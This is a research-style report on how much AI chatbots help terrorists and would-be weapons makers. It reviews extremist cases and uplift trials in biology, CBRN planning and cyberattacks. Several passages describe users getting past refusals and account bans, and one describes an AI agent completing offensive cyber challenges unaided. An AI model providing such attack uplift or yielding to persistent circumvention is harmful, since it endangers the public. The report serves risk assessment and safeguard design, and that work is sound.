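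Former members said that chatbots helped them understand captured equipment, make more powerful explosives and plan attacks with fewer fighters. One recalled an attack in which 60 of 200 fighters died, and said AI helped the group learn that sending only 20 sometimes made sense. AI also helped with problems that required no secret knowledge, such as getting motorcycles across defensive trenches. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that Juelich told AFP the new part was being able to ask specific questions and get step-by-step answers.

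Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities. Former members described events from memory and may have credited the chatbots with gains that came from elsewhere. The Islamic State had long passed weapons skills, drone knowledge and tactical advice to its affiliates through the same networks that brought the AI training, so better attacks after 2023 could have several causes. Some former members said they were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but neither faction had acquired CBRN weapons.

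### Lone attackers who consulted chatbots

*AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), from the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, counts more than 30 public cases in which AI helped with the practical side of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. These are deaths in attacks where someone used AI, and many of those people might have died anyway.

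One of the best-known cases is the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025. Police called it the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device, according to *Overlooking the obvious*, a Breaking Defense opinion article by Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank. The bomber was an experienced soldier serving in the US Army's Special Forces. He killed only himself.

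Indian investigators accused a man linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch of using YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an explosive weapon, in connection with a bombing in Delhi in November 2025. He evidently lacked some of the knowledge he needed or wanted to check what he knew, but his use of YouTube suggests that ChatGPT was not his only possible source.

Brobst also cites a Canadian school shooter who allegedly consulted ChatGPT before an attack in February 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that the shooting, at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, left eight dead and at least 25 injured. Shooting people at close range takes little technical skill, so a chatbot could probably improve a shooter's ability less than a bomber's. It might still affect whether or how soon a person attacks.

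In other cases even the use of AI is uncertain. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* says only that the perpetrators of attacks in Pirkkala, Finland, and in Florida may have used AI to plan them. Public accounts of lone attackers usually report that the person consulted a chatbot and sometimes include what they asked, but they almost never show what the person could have done without it. Measuring that difference requires a control group, which only experiments on volunteers provide.

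### Ordinary attacks and rare disasters

Many terrorism analysts expect AI to make the most difference to familiar kinds of attack. In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian argue that terrorist groups are cautious about new methods because failure can expose or destroy them, and groups with a reliable method have little reason to take that risk. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of attacks in the past decade. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors" and no dramatic rise in highly sophisticated attacks.

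Byman had written about the incompetence of violent extremists 16 years earlier. He and Subrahmanian doubt that AI will fix it, because a chatbot does not give people experience or trusted colleagues. But according to CSIS, even small improvements matter, especially where lone actors are already dangerous or a capable group is carrying out many attacks.

Brobst expects a larger effect. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which he says killed five people, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with. But he notes that the Oklahoma City bombers drew on military training, which a chatbot can't fully replace. The attacks also differed in other ways, including their targets. His comparison shows that some conventional attacks are much deadlier than others, but not how much of that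 gap a chatbot's advice would close.

Brobst wants AI developers to give conventional attacks about as much attention as CBRN weapons, because terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. Tech Against Terrorism similarly complains that government reviews of new models concentrate on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks and treat terrorism as secondary.

The counterargument is that rare skilled or unusually motivated people could cause far more deaths than all ordinary attackers combined. CSIS partly agrees. It sees the greatest biological danger in nihilists, cults such as Aum Shinrikyo and others who want mass death instead of political change, since they have no supporters to lose. Anthropic is more concerned about governments. Its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain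 offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, which powerful models could speed up.

An invented example shows why the dispute is hard to settle. Suppose terrorists kill 8,000 people a year with conventional weapons, and AI makes their attacks 10 percent deadlier, adding 800 deaths a year. If a biological attack would kill a million people, AI would add the same expected number of deaths by raising the yearly chance of such an attack by only 0.08 percentage points, or 1 in 1,250. Even then, there would be a 92 percent chance that a century would pass without an attack caused by that increase. A long record of conventional attacks is therefore weak evidence about whether AI has added that much risk.

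The argument for focusing on skilled users also depends on AI giving them something they don't already have. The suspected state group in Anthropic's study clearly gained speed and scale in its cyberattacks. The biological evidence is weaker. The avian influenza researcher among the five scientists got mostly clerical help from old models, such as drafting a grant application quickly, which is far from help with building a weapon. Later models are much stronger, so these cases give a low estimate of what a skilled user could gain today.

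Many security specialists still worry most about people with less skill. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Seventy percent thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop a biological weapon, or that it will within two to three years. They saw the chief threat as a lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states. Their view is compatible with the conventional-attack argument for most extremists, but it differs on whether some of the people who gain the ability to make biological weapons would choose to use it.

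### Who goes undetected

Company records cover only people whom the company noticed on its own service. Skilled users may be missing from them because they are better at hiding, as Anthropic suggests, or because they don't use a monitored service. An open-weight model is one that its developer has released for download, so anyone can run it on their own computer, where the developer cannot see what they ask. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generating models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on 26 May 2026, though most are of little use to an attacker. Setting up a model takes some technical ability, so this route probably keeps more skilled people than beginners out of the companies' records.

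Suppose, for example, that 1,000 unskilled and 100 skilled people misuse a company's model in each half of a year. The company catches 50 percent of the unskilled people in both halves. It catches 10 percent of the skilled people in the first half and, after improving its detection, 40 percent in the second.

| | Unskilled | Skilled | Skilled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misusers, each half-year | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
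| Caught, first half | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Caught, second half | 500 | 40 | 7% |

The company's records would show four times as many skilled misusers in the second half, even though their true number had not changed. The records would still understate skilled misusers' share of all misusers. Better detection could likewise have produced some of the rise from 33.5 to 56.1 percent in Anthropic's cyber study, and nobody outside Anthropic can work out how much.

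Published case studies have the opposite bias, because companies pick cases that are new or alarming. The 832 accounts probably under-represent careful experts, while the operations in Anthropic's September report over-represent accomplished attackers. Averaging the two would not give the true mix of skill levels.

Counting accounts is also an unreliable way to count people. The orthopoxvirus grant application came from an account that a reseller ran for more than a dozen unrelated customers, while other operators hold many accounts. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform in the first virus case, the platform's operator returned within days. Counting each new account as another attacker would overstate the number of people and give extra weight to the most persistent ones.

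Arrests and interviews help fill some of the gaps because they don't depend on a company's monitoring. Police found chatbot use after attacks, and Juelich learned of Boko Haram's chatbot use from former members. Her interviewees named several of the largest commercial services, including ChatGPT and Claude, and said they could keep using them despite refusals and blocked accounts. So, at least in 2023 and 2024, safeguards failed to keep an organised group off services the companies controlled.

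Comparing independent sources could give a rough idea of how many misusers a company misses. If police found chatbot accounts belonging to 40 violent plotters, and the company had already banned ten of them for planning violence, its detection rate among such people would be about 25 percent. The rate among all violent plotters would probably be lower, because people who evade the police are likely to be better at evading the company too.

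## Who takes part in uplift studies, and what have the studies found?

Bans, arrests and interviews show who has tried to use AI for harm, but rarely how much it helped them. Uplift studies are designed to measure that help. Researchers have mostly recruited students, staff and contractors with little training in the relevant field, and in a few cases scientists with doctorates. The task matters as much as the participants, so two studies with similar participants can seem to contradict each other because one tested written answers and the other tested hands-on work.

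### Early studies of written plans

In a RAND study published in 2024, 45 participants, some with backgrounds in biology and some with experience using language models, worked in teams of three. Each team had seven weeks to plan a biological attack on paper, with at most 80 hours of work per person. RAND assigned each team to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a chatbot, and specialists graded how workable the plans were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which reviews earlier trials alongside its own, gives a p-value of 0.64 for RAND's comparison. If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one RAND found would occur by chance about 64 percent of the time. With only 15 teams, though, RAND could easily have missed a real effect, and its chatbots dated from the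 summer of 2023.

OpenAI ran a larger trial, also published in 2024, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants had about five hours to answer questions on the stages of creating a biological threat, and specialists marked the answers out of ten. On average, the PhDs with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than the PhDs without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points.

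None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. Each group had only about 25 people. The PhDs also used a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests than the public one, so their larger gain may partly reflect a more helpful model. Anthropic tested 30 experts on Claude 3 in the same year and found no significant uplift either.

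A trial a year later found bigger gains. Anthropic had groups of eight to ten people spend up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon, according to *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic hired the participants through two contracting firms, Sepal AI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, and people using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter protections.

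In groups of eight to ten, one or two unusually able people can shift the average substantially. A plan can also score higher and still not work. After a similar trial of an earlier Claude model, Anthropic said that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The institute credited none of the other six companies with an uplift trial. It apparently did not count OpenAI's 2024 study, perhaps because that study tested an older model.

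### Novices in the laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 scored higher than 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a novice could use that ability to do laboratory work. Luca Righetti, whose risk assessment for GovAI came out the same year, set out to answer the question with Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts. He describes how in a 2026 post for METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

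*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of its kind, with 153 adults recruited around Boston through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the laboratory methods the trial would use. Eighty-one percent were undergraduates. Half came from the biological sciences, a third from other STEM subjects and the rest from the humanities and other fields. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus on completion.

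Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks used harmless materials and together resembled the work of producing a virus. Staff taught them safety but no laboratory technique, and they had to work out for themselves which items they needed from an inventory. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before Hong and colleagues randomly split them into two groups. One group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other could use the internet, but with all AI tools blocked. Neither group could ask other people for help.

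Three of the tasks made up the core sequence, and the main outcome was completing all three. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). These counts are too small to show whether the AI was useful. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances of completing each, so one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8 percent.

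The researchers had expected far more people to finish, and planned the trial around completion rates of 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. A panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 percent. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered success rates by about a quarter or more than doubled them, but a fivefold gain looks very unlikely.

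There were clearer signs that AI helped people make partial progress. With AI, 69 percent of participants succeeded in keeping human cells alive and growing, compared with 55 percent without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80 and 63 percent, a significant difference. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

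Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models had helped, while the internet group grew more confident that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. People who used AI more did not do better on the cell task.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, with results that lean towards AI. The researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and gave five of them OpenAI's o1 model plus the internet and the other five the internet alone. The task, which takes about three days, was to get harmless bacteria to make a particular protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded,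 compared with one of the five without.

A second attempt added one success to each group, which makes four of five with AI and two of five without, although the paper reports three for the group without AI. Either way, ten people are too few to show much. Specialists also stepped in when participants got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues treat the trial as a pilot and argue that future studies should focus on how AI helps or hinders people at each step. For example, in this trial a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none.

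### Novices at a computer

AI makes a much larger difference when novices only have to answer questions or write code. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, reports a study of 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English, philosophy and political science, and answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program. They usually did one coding or design task each, and were randomly assigned to work with or without AI.

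Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task. Most of those who answered the written questions were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for good results, so they had little reason to cheat. The AI group could use several leading models from mid-2025 and compare their answers. Some participants already had experience testing language models, which is unusual in the general public.

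Zhang and colleagues report that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is roughly three and a half times as high.

The gains varied by task. On the virology troubleshooting questions that OpenAI also uses, novices scored 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without it, while experts without AI had averaged 22 percent. Novices with AI also beat experts on two of the other three question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90, so some of the novices' lead may come from the extra time. Nobody has tested experts with both the extra time and AI.

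On the longest task, people with AI did slightly worse than people without it (53 percent against 58 percent). Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed most of the help AI could have given, which was to find and explain that paper. The materials participants start with can matter as much as their training.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On one set of laboratory questions, the models alone scored 49 percent and novices using them scored 25 percent. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Almost 90 percent of the AI group gave no indication that the models' safeguards had hindered them, though that figure would include anyone who met a refusal and did not mention it.

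### Why the laboratory and computer results differ

The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, contrasts the two trials and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The preference for YouTube fits this explanation, since a video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like.

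Hong and colleagues also suspected that novices couldn't make full use of the models. In standard tests, experts write the questions, using precise terms and including the information a model needs. A novice may leave out a vital detail, miss a wrong answer, or not know what to ask next. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could process photographs of failed experiments.

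Hong and colleagues' data already hinted at a third explanation. The AI group did worse than the internet group on only one of 22 steps, which was choosing the right starting materials from a supplied set at the end of a task that begins at a computer. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked closely at that task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, 56 of them correctly according to the original analysis. Only 12 then completed the task. That made it look as though most people knew what to do but lacked the skill to do it.

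The notebooks were evidence against that interpretation. Many people had requested the correct items along with others, then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues raised their count of people who failed at choosing materials from four to 27. Another four people chose the right materials but the wrong method.

| Participants with AI | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
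| Chose the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a method that could work | not separated | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Completed, as a share of those with a workable approach | 21% | 41% |

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 often gave wrong advice about which materials and method to use, especially when participants asked vague questions. Models from 2026 no longer made several of the most damaging mistakes. If all 60 participants had used the right materials and method and 41 percent had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice the actual number.

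That figure is optimistic, because the 29 people who chose correctly may have been more careful than the others, and so more likely to succeed at the bench too. Even on the generous assumption, most people with a workable approach still failed, so hands-on skill remained a serious obstacle. A novice would also have to complete the two other tasks in the core sequence. But the reanalysis shows that some of the failure came from the models rather than the participants, and models can improve in a few months. No one has yet published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models.

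The reanalysis also helps explain why deferring to the models helped participants in one trial and hurt them in the other. The models were usually better than the novices at the computer tasks, so participants gained by copying the models' answers. In the laboratory, people who trusted a confident but wrong recommendation could lose days before they saw that it had failed.

### People with one college course

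Amazon's trial, the largest so far, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear planning. Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people through professors, student mailing lists and social media. More than 2,000 registered, and 527 produced usable plans. For chemistry, biology and radiation, participants needed at least one completed college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have finished a degree in it. The nuclear part had no minimum requirement. Gupta and colleagues excluded complete beginners because they thought beginners could not act on a model's advice. They also excluded people with training, who they thought could already plan an attack without it.

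Participants played a fictional attacker, usually a lone actor with $7,500 to spend. They spent six hours writing a plan with either an unreleased model or an ordinary search engine. Some of the search engine group later spent four more hours revising their plans with the model. Forty-six technical specialists and 32 specialists in terrorist operations, some of whom covered more than one field, graded the plans without knowing which involved AI.

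Amazon counted uplift as material only if the model improved the same measure both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. Each improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the measure's scale. Only the radiological plans met this test. Chemical plans improved on some operational measures after revision but not on the science. Biological plans showed the least uplift, although experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19 percent of cases. A model can therefore give good instruction without helping its users write better plans, at least within a day. Amazon strengthened the model's protections and reported that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

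Gupta and colleagues also asked whether the plans were reliable enough to worry about, using a threshold based on recorded attacks. Of 89 biological plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent, 23 led to its use, so they set the threshold for delivery at 26 percent. The technical specialists gave the AI-assisted biological plans a 7 percent chance of reaching delivery. But attack databases miss many failed attempts, so the real rate is probably lower than 26 percent and the threshold too high.

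The result also depended on how Amazon combined the ratings. The technical panel put the biological plans' chance of causing mass casualties at 2.6 percent, and the operational panel put it at 19.6 percent. Amazon used the lower figure, which was below its 4 percent threshold. The average of the two would have been well above it. Taking the lower figure makes sense if an attack needs both the science and the operation to work and each panel rates only its own part, but both panels were asked about the whole plan.

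### Scientists with doctorates

Since 2025, Anthropic has run most of the published trials with highly trained biologists. It needs them because its upper thresholds concern how much a model helps people who already have training. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists two uplift trials, one on open-ended biology and one on writing a virology protocol. Its card for Claude Mythos Preview, released that April, also lists two, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario.

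In the virology trials, biologists with PhD-level training write out a detailed procedure, and graders score it against a list of required elements. Participants who used Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. In the 2026 trials, with 33 biologists, those using the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for the internet group, a significant difference. The internet group's low score shows that someone with a doctorate in biology can't necessarily write a sound procedure outside their own specialty.

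Graders also counted critical failures, mistakes serious enough to stop a procedure from working. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, people assisted by Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people assisted by Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those assisted by Opus 4.5. No one produced a complete protocol. In the catastrophic scenario, graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

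Participants using the older Opus 4.5 averaged about one fewer failure than those using Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 is the stronger model on most tests and the groups were small, so a difference of that size may be just noise. The Mythos Preview group averaged only 1.3 fewer failures than the Opus 4.5 group. That lead probably reflects real progress, but the trial alone can't establish that.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, later in 2026, again relied heavily on the judgement of a small number of experts, and only three of them assessed how much the model helped with chemical weapons. Few people have the necessary expertise, and each has to spend hours or days on a single model.

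A biologist with years at the bench may get results from a good written procedure far more often than an undergraduate would, and may also notice the errors that misled Active Site's participants. These expert trials did not measure either ability, because they all took place on paper.

### Novices and technical users in one cyber trial

Skill levels are hard to compare across separate trials because the tasks, models and grading differ. RAND avoided this problem in a study for the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, by giving novices and technically experienced people the same simulated attacks. The study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Some of the technical participants had worked in cybersecurity.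 Half of the participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

Participants had eight hours to work through three chains of linked challenges. Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Aguirre and colleagues consider this limited evidence that AI narrows the gap between skill levels, because most of the differences were not statistically significant.

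The comparison is uncertain, even by a rough calculation. Suppose the two skill levels were equal in size, with about 39 people in each group. If around half of them complete a challenge, two groups must differ by about 22 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual level, so an 18-point gain is not significant. The gap between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain is 13 points, with a margin of error of about 31 points either way, so the true gap could easily run in the opposite direction.

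The novices' gain came mostly at the start of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this onboarding and think that AI gave people either basic skills or the motivation to continue. If motivation explains some of the gain, AI could also raise the attempt rate, because a real beginner who would have given up after an hour might continue.

Half of the people with AI got at least one refusal, and 40 percent of those had to follow up three or more times to get an answer. The safeguards slowed people down but did not stop them. Zhang and colleagues found that safeguards hardly slowed people down in biology, possibly because the tasks in their study looked more like ordinary science.

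RAND's results were soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running two Claude models available in April 2026. Claude Code lets a model carry out work on a computer by itself. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking, and a person only had to step in when a process got stuck.

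The second study had no volunteers and therefore no control group, so it doesn't strictly measure uplift. But it makes the difference between novices and technical users look much less important for these challenges. Anyone able to install Claude Code could have completed chains that nearly all of the 157 participants had failed to complete. Sperisen and colleagues stress that the simulated networks had no defenders. A real target's defenders may also use AI.

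### The results by participants' skill

The table lists the trials from the least to the most skilled participants. The order is approximate because several samples were mixed and a cyber novice may hold a degree in another subject.

| Participants | Number | Task and time | Main result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with no laboratory experience | 10 | Laboratory, about 3 days | First attempt: 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without | Romero-Severson and colleagues |
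| Little or no experience of complex biology experiments | 57 | Computer, up to 13 hours | About 17% correct with AI, 5% without | Zhang and colleagues |
| Cyber novices | part of 157 | Simulated attacks, 8 hours | 18 points higher on the easiest chain, not significant | Aguirre and colleagues |
| At most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | 153 | Laboratory, 8 weeks | Core tasks: 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | Hong and colleagues |
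| Contractors hired by Anthropic | 8–10 per group | Written plan, up to 2 days | Scores 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, 2025 |
| Usually at least one college course, no degree in the field | 527 | Written plan, 6 hours, some 4 more | Material uplift for radiological plans only | Gupta and colleagues |
| Students with a biology course | 50 | Written answers, 5 hours | Accuracy up 0.25 points of 10, not significant | OpenAI, 2024 |
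| Technical cyber participants | part of 157 | Simulated attacks, 8 hours | 5 points higher on the easiest chain, not significant | Aguirre and colleagues |
| Teams of mixed background | 45 | Written plan, 7 weeks | No significant difference | RAND, 2024 |
| Biologists with doctorates | 50 | Written answers, 5 hours | Accuracy up 0.88 points of 10, not significant | OpenAI, 2024 |
| Biologists with PhD-level training | 33 | Written protocol | 0.64 of 1 with AI, 0.37 without | Anthropic, 2026 |

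The type of task and the date of the model seem to explain uplift better than participants' skill, which does not predict it in any simple way. The largest gains came in written or computer work with models from 2025 onwards, among people ranging from philosophy graduates to PhD biologists. But such work did not always produce a gain. Amazon's unreleased model gave material uplift only for radiological plans, and most differences in RAND's cyber trial, which used 2025 models, were not statistically significant.

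Trials that allow a direct comparison between skill levels have had conflicting results. In OpenAI's trial, PhDs gained more from AI than students did, while in RAND's, novices gained more than technical participants, but neither difference was reliable. Active Site found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but its entry rule excluded anyone with much experience.

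*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. The idea is plausible, and the vague questions in Active Site's transcripts support it indirectly. But nobody has measured how much AI raises the success rate of biology graduates in the laboratory, where the idea would matter most. These graduates would be more skilled than Active Site's volunteers and less skilled than Anthropic's. The published laboratory trials recruited only novices, and the trials with trained biologists assessed only written work.

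## How far do study participants resemble real attackers?

Researchers cannot recruit real attackers for an uplift study. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that studies of malicious people have to use stand-ins such as students, professionals or specialists, whose motives, incentives and constraints differ from a real adversary's. Some of these differences affect both groups in a trial equally. For example, a well-equipped laboratory may make everyone more likely to finish, which raises the success rate but leaves the ratio between the AI group and the internet group unchanged. Differences that help or hinder one group more than the other distort the measured uplift.

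### Volunteers and attackers compared

The table shows which way each difference probably biases the Active Site laboratory trial, judged against someone really trying to make a weapon.

| Feature of the trial | Measured success rate | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers had almost no bench experience | Too low for trained attackers | Unclear |
| Hourly pay instead of conviction | Too low for determined attackers | Unclear |
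| 156 hours of work over eight weeks | Too low | Depends on the measure |
| Four hours of training in using AI | Too low in the AI group | Too low |
| No help from other people | Too low | Probably too high |
| AI safety filters switched off | Too high in the AI group | Too high for users of commercial services |
| Laboratory and materials supplied | Much too high | Unclear |
| No need for secrecy | Too high | Unclear |
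| Entry rules that favour reliable people | Probably too high | Unclear |

Of the volunteers, 84 percent scored 10 or less on a 30-point survey of biology experience. They were much less skilled than the people who ran Aum Shinrikyo's programmes, but probably better educated than most recent plotters in the West. Hong and colleagues found that volunteers using the internet were more likely to succeed at growing cells if they did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning, and the link was about as strong among those using AI. A sample made up mostly of Boston undergraduates may therefore overstate how often less able people would succeed, while giving little evidence about whether AI would help them more or less.

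Motive is harder to imitate. The paid volunteers attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, but a committed attacker might also work at night, spend their savings and start again after a tenth failure. Many real plotters, though, lose interest or call off their plans. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant a fictional attacker's life history, route to radicalisation and motives. This may help participants reason from the attacker's point of view, but it cannot make them afraid of arrest or willing to give up years of their lives.

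Larger rewards for success would make volunteers more like determined attackers, but they would also give the control group a reason to cheat by using AI. In the Active Site trial, four of the 76 people in the internet-only control group admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

The trial's 156 hours amount to about four weeks of full-time work, and the rules banned studying at home. Aum worked on biological weapons for years. More time would raise success rates in both groups, but it could reduce the ratio between those rates while widening the gap in percentage points. Suppose that in any eight-week period an internet user has a 5 percent chance of completing a task and an AI user has a 10 percent chance. After 12 such periods, or nearly two years, 46 percent of the internet users and 72 percent of the AI users would have succeeded. The ratio would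 fall from 2 to about 1.6, while the gap would grow from 5 percentage points to 26. Real chances would not stay constant, since some people learn and others give up.

Participants' limited practice with AI almost certainly makes estimates of uplift too low. In the Active Site study, some volunteers hardly used the models over the eight weeks, while others exchanged up to 1.4 million tokens (words or parts of words). One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. The Active Site data support this only weakly, because volunteers with more experience of chatbots did not clearly benefit more.

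The rules on tools could bias the measured uplift in either direction. Both groups could read online forums but could not post questions, send emails or use messaging apps. A real attacker with a plausible cover story could ask a stranger for help or hire a tutor. Banning human help probably hurt the internet group more, because the AI group could still ask a model for advice, so the measured uplift is probably too high. The ban is realistic, though, for an attacker too afraid of exposure to ask anyone. The volunteers could also use only general-purpose models from three companies. Hong and colleagues note that newer models built for biology make fewer errors, and warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

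The supplied laboratory affects the success rate most. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a workplace, and it split the work into separate tasks. If only one would-be attacker in ten could get a usable laboratory, the AI group's completion rate of 5.2 percent would fall to about 0.5 percent. The ratio between the groups would stay the same only if AI did not help people get a laboratory. If AI doubled the chance of getting one, it would also double the overall success rate, and the trial would not measure that effect. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of developing a biological weapon is less well understood than the laboratory side.

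Written trials leave out even more. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people played novice attackers and wrote plans, ten with the company's Beam model and ten with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Reflection acknowledges that the trial did not capture tacit knowledge, laboratory skill or access to materials, and that its results were not statistically significant. The trial was designed to measure what releasing Beam would add to what attackers already have. Because it had no internet-only group, it cannot show how much AI helps novices in total.

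Volunteers can also work openly. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that fear of detection usually leads secret programmes to organise themselves in ways that slow learning. She cites Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum, where the mere prospect of an inspection or police activity could lead a programme to pause work, move equipment or destroy material.

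Finally, the entry rules favoured dependable people. Volunteers had to complete safety training, accept random assignment, follow laboratory rules and be free for eight weeks. The rules did not mention violent views, but a hostile or erratic person would have struggled to meet these requirements. Such people are common among real attackers and would probably be worse at careful, repetitive work.

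Nobody has measured most of these biases, so their combined effect is unknown. More time, motivation and practice could raise a 5 percent completion rate at most twentyfold, to 100 percent, whereas having to find a laboratory and stay hidden could cut it by a much larger factor. The trial therefore probably overstates how often novices like its volunteers would succeed in a real attempt. But it probably understates how much AI would help them in late 2026, because models have improved and people have had more practice using them.

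### Novices or experts

Some critics say that novice trials study the wrong people, because the best-known biological attackers had training and a model's advice is most useful to people who know what to ask and can spot mistakes. Google and Anthropic have had specialists try to get dangerous help from their models, and Transformer reports that the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices, partly by being too agreeable and leaving out detail. The critics expect people with some training to benefit from AI months or years before untrained volunteers succeed with it, so a company that waited for novices to succeed before strengthening its safeguards would act too late. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices.

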